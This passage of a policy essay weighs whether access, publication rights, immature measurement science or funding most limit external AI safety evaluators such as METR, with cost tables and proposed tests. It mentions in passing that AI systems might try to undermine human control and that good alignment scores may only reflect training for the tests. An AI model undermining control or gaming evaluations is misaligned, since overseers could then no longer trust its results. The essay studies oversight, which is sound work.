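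Other evaluators put access first for a more practical reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The behavior behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so spending more on testing finished models would not have caught it. The risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn about those procedures by testing the model. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator and would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but the point about timing is sound.

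Evaluators who have access also need to know what to measure. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science is at a very early stage. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only reflect training for those tests.

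Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk mainly about "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of these claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Outside investigators should instead form hypotheses about the risk and find ways to test them. They should also publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other researchers can reach their own conclusions. Publication makes it easier to see which evaluators are good, and harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

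The November assessment falls well short of this ideal. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because companies have secrets to protect and evaluators have limited capacity. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but left out the instructions the investigators gave their AI analysts.

EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeating a test requires knowing how the first evaluator did it, so redactions can also make tests harder to repeat.

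### The case that resources matter more

Cotra's proposal would itself be expensive, since producing far more evidence takes researchers and computing. METR has about 35 employees, according to figures Gyges cites, so the team at Anthropic is about a sixth of its staff. Teams of the same size at five companies would need 30 people, leaving only about five to build new tests, examine models before release or investigate incidents.

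Confidentiality makes the shortage worse. Anthropic requires METR's other employees to stay out of the team's work, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR therefore can't easily move a specialist from one company to another for a week, or have the same experts review evidence from every company.

Reviewing what a company provides also takes a lot of work. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on chemical and biological weapons. It received 110 pages of additional material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, 春夏冬 reports. If many more companies offered access like this, there would soon be too few evaluators to use it. The US Treasury's handful of evaluation staff and the complaints of California's industry groups suggest that the field has few evaluators now.

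More money would let evaluators hire, though hiring would take time. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. By August it had commitments worth 14 times that amount. METR credits its donors with helping it recruit experienced managers, as well as researchers from leading PhD programs. Its success shows that a well-known evaluator can raise large sums, but it is weak evidence about the many smaller groups that can't.

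Even $71 million wouldn't last METR long if it had to buy its own tokens. Six people cost about $1.5 million a year at TasteVal's salary rate. Using AI analysts as heavily as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation, at about $67,000 a day, would add nearly $17 million over 250 working days. The table shows how long METR's commitments would last if it spent them on nothing else.

| | One team of six | Five teams of six |
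|---|---|---|
| Companies donate the tokens | 48 years | 10 years |
| METR buys the tokens | 4 years | 9 months |

METR is unlikely to need that much analysis every day, and the figures leave out offices and management. But the figures suggest that METR could pay its staff for a long time and still depend on AI companies for computing. A company could therefore limit an investigation by donating fewer tokens, without expelling the evaluators.

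Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly because the pooled or public funding Anthropic has called for does not exist yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, or $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's total commitments. Anthropic is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would cover their own costs.

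This is the best argument that money matters, because it also explains some of the weaknesses Gyges criticizes. With enough public or pooled funding, evaluators could buy their own tokens and turn down a company's money. But they would still need the company's permission to come in, and they would still have friends among its employees.

The evidence suggests that access and publication rights limited METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 more than money did. METR had funding, and its November assessment lost the most to redactions. This could easily change if other companies followed Anthropic. If ten companies wanted embedded evaluators, they would need several organizations like METR, most of which don't exist yet.

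### What would tell the two views apart

METR tentatively plans to repeat its four-company study in late 2026 with far more money. If the new study covers more companies and answers questions that there wasn't time for in the first, money was probably a serious constraint. It probably wasn't if the new study has the same gaps because companies refused access or removed evidence. The comparison will be easiest to interpret if the companies offer roughly the same terms as before.

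Evaluators could make such comparisons easier by giving a reason for every question they leave unanswered: too little time or staff, no access, redaction, or no known method. METR's list of what it could and couldn't discuss in November already does this for redactions. A few dozen reports with the full set of reasons would show which obstacle is most common and whether it is the same for small groups as for METR.

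It would also help to know how many offers of access evaluators turn down. If companies are willing to admit evaluators but have to wait for them, the main constraint is probably staff or money, whereas if trained evaluators are waiting for permission, it is probably access.

Anthropic's response to the October review will help show how much authority evaluators have. METR recommended a full test of the monitoring system, and judging by its earlier three-week exercise, this would probably cost very little by Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic hasn't allowed the test after a year, cost will not be a convincing explanation.

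Falling prices could also show whether money is the main constraint. If it is, a tenfold drop in the cost of automated evaluation over two years should lead outsiders to publish many more evaluations, including ones of powerful models that only well-funded groups can test today. If the increase is limited to models that anyone can download, lack of access is probably holding back evaluations of the others.

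Finding out whether the science is good enough would require a different test, in which two evaluators separately estimate the risk from the same evidence. If they had the same access and ample budgets but reached very different conclusions, the likely reason would be the lack of settled measures. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators at the third level, each publishing its own analysis, which would make this comparison possible.
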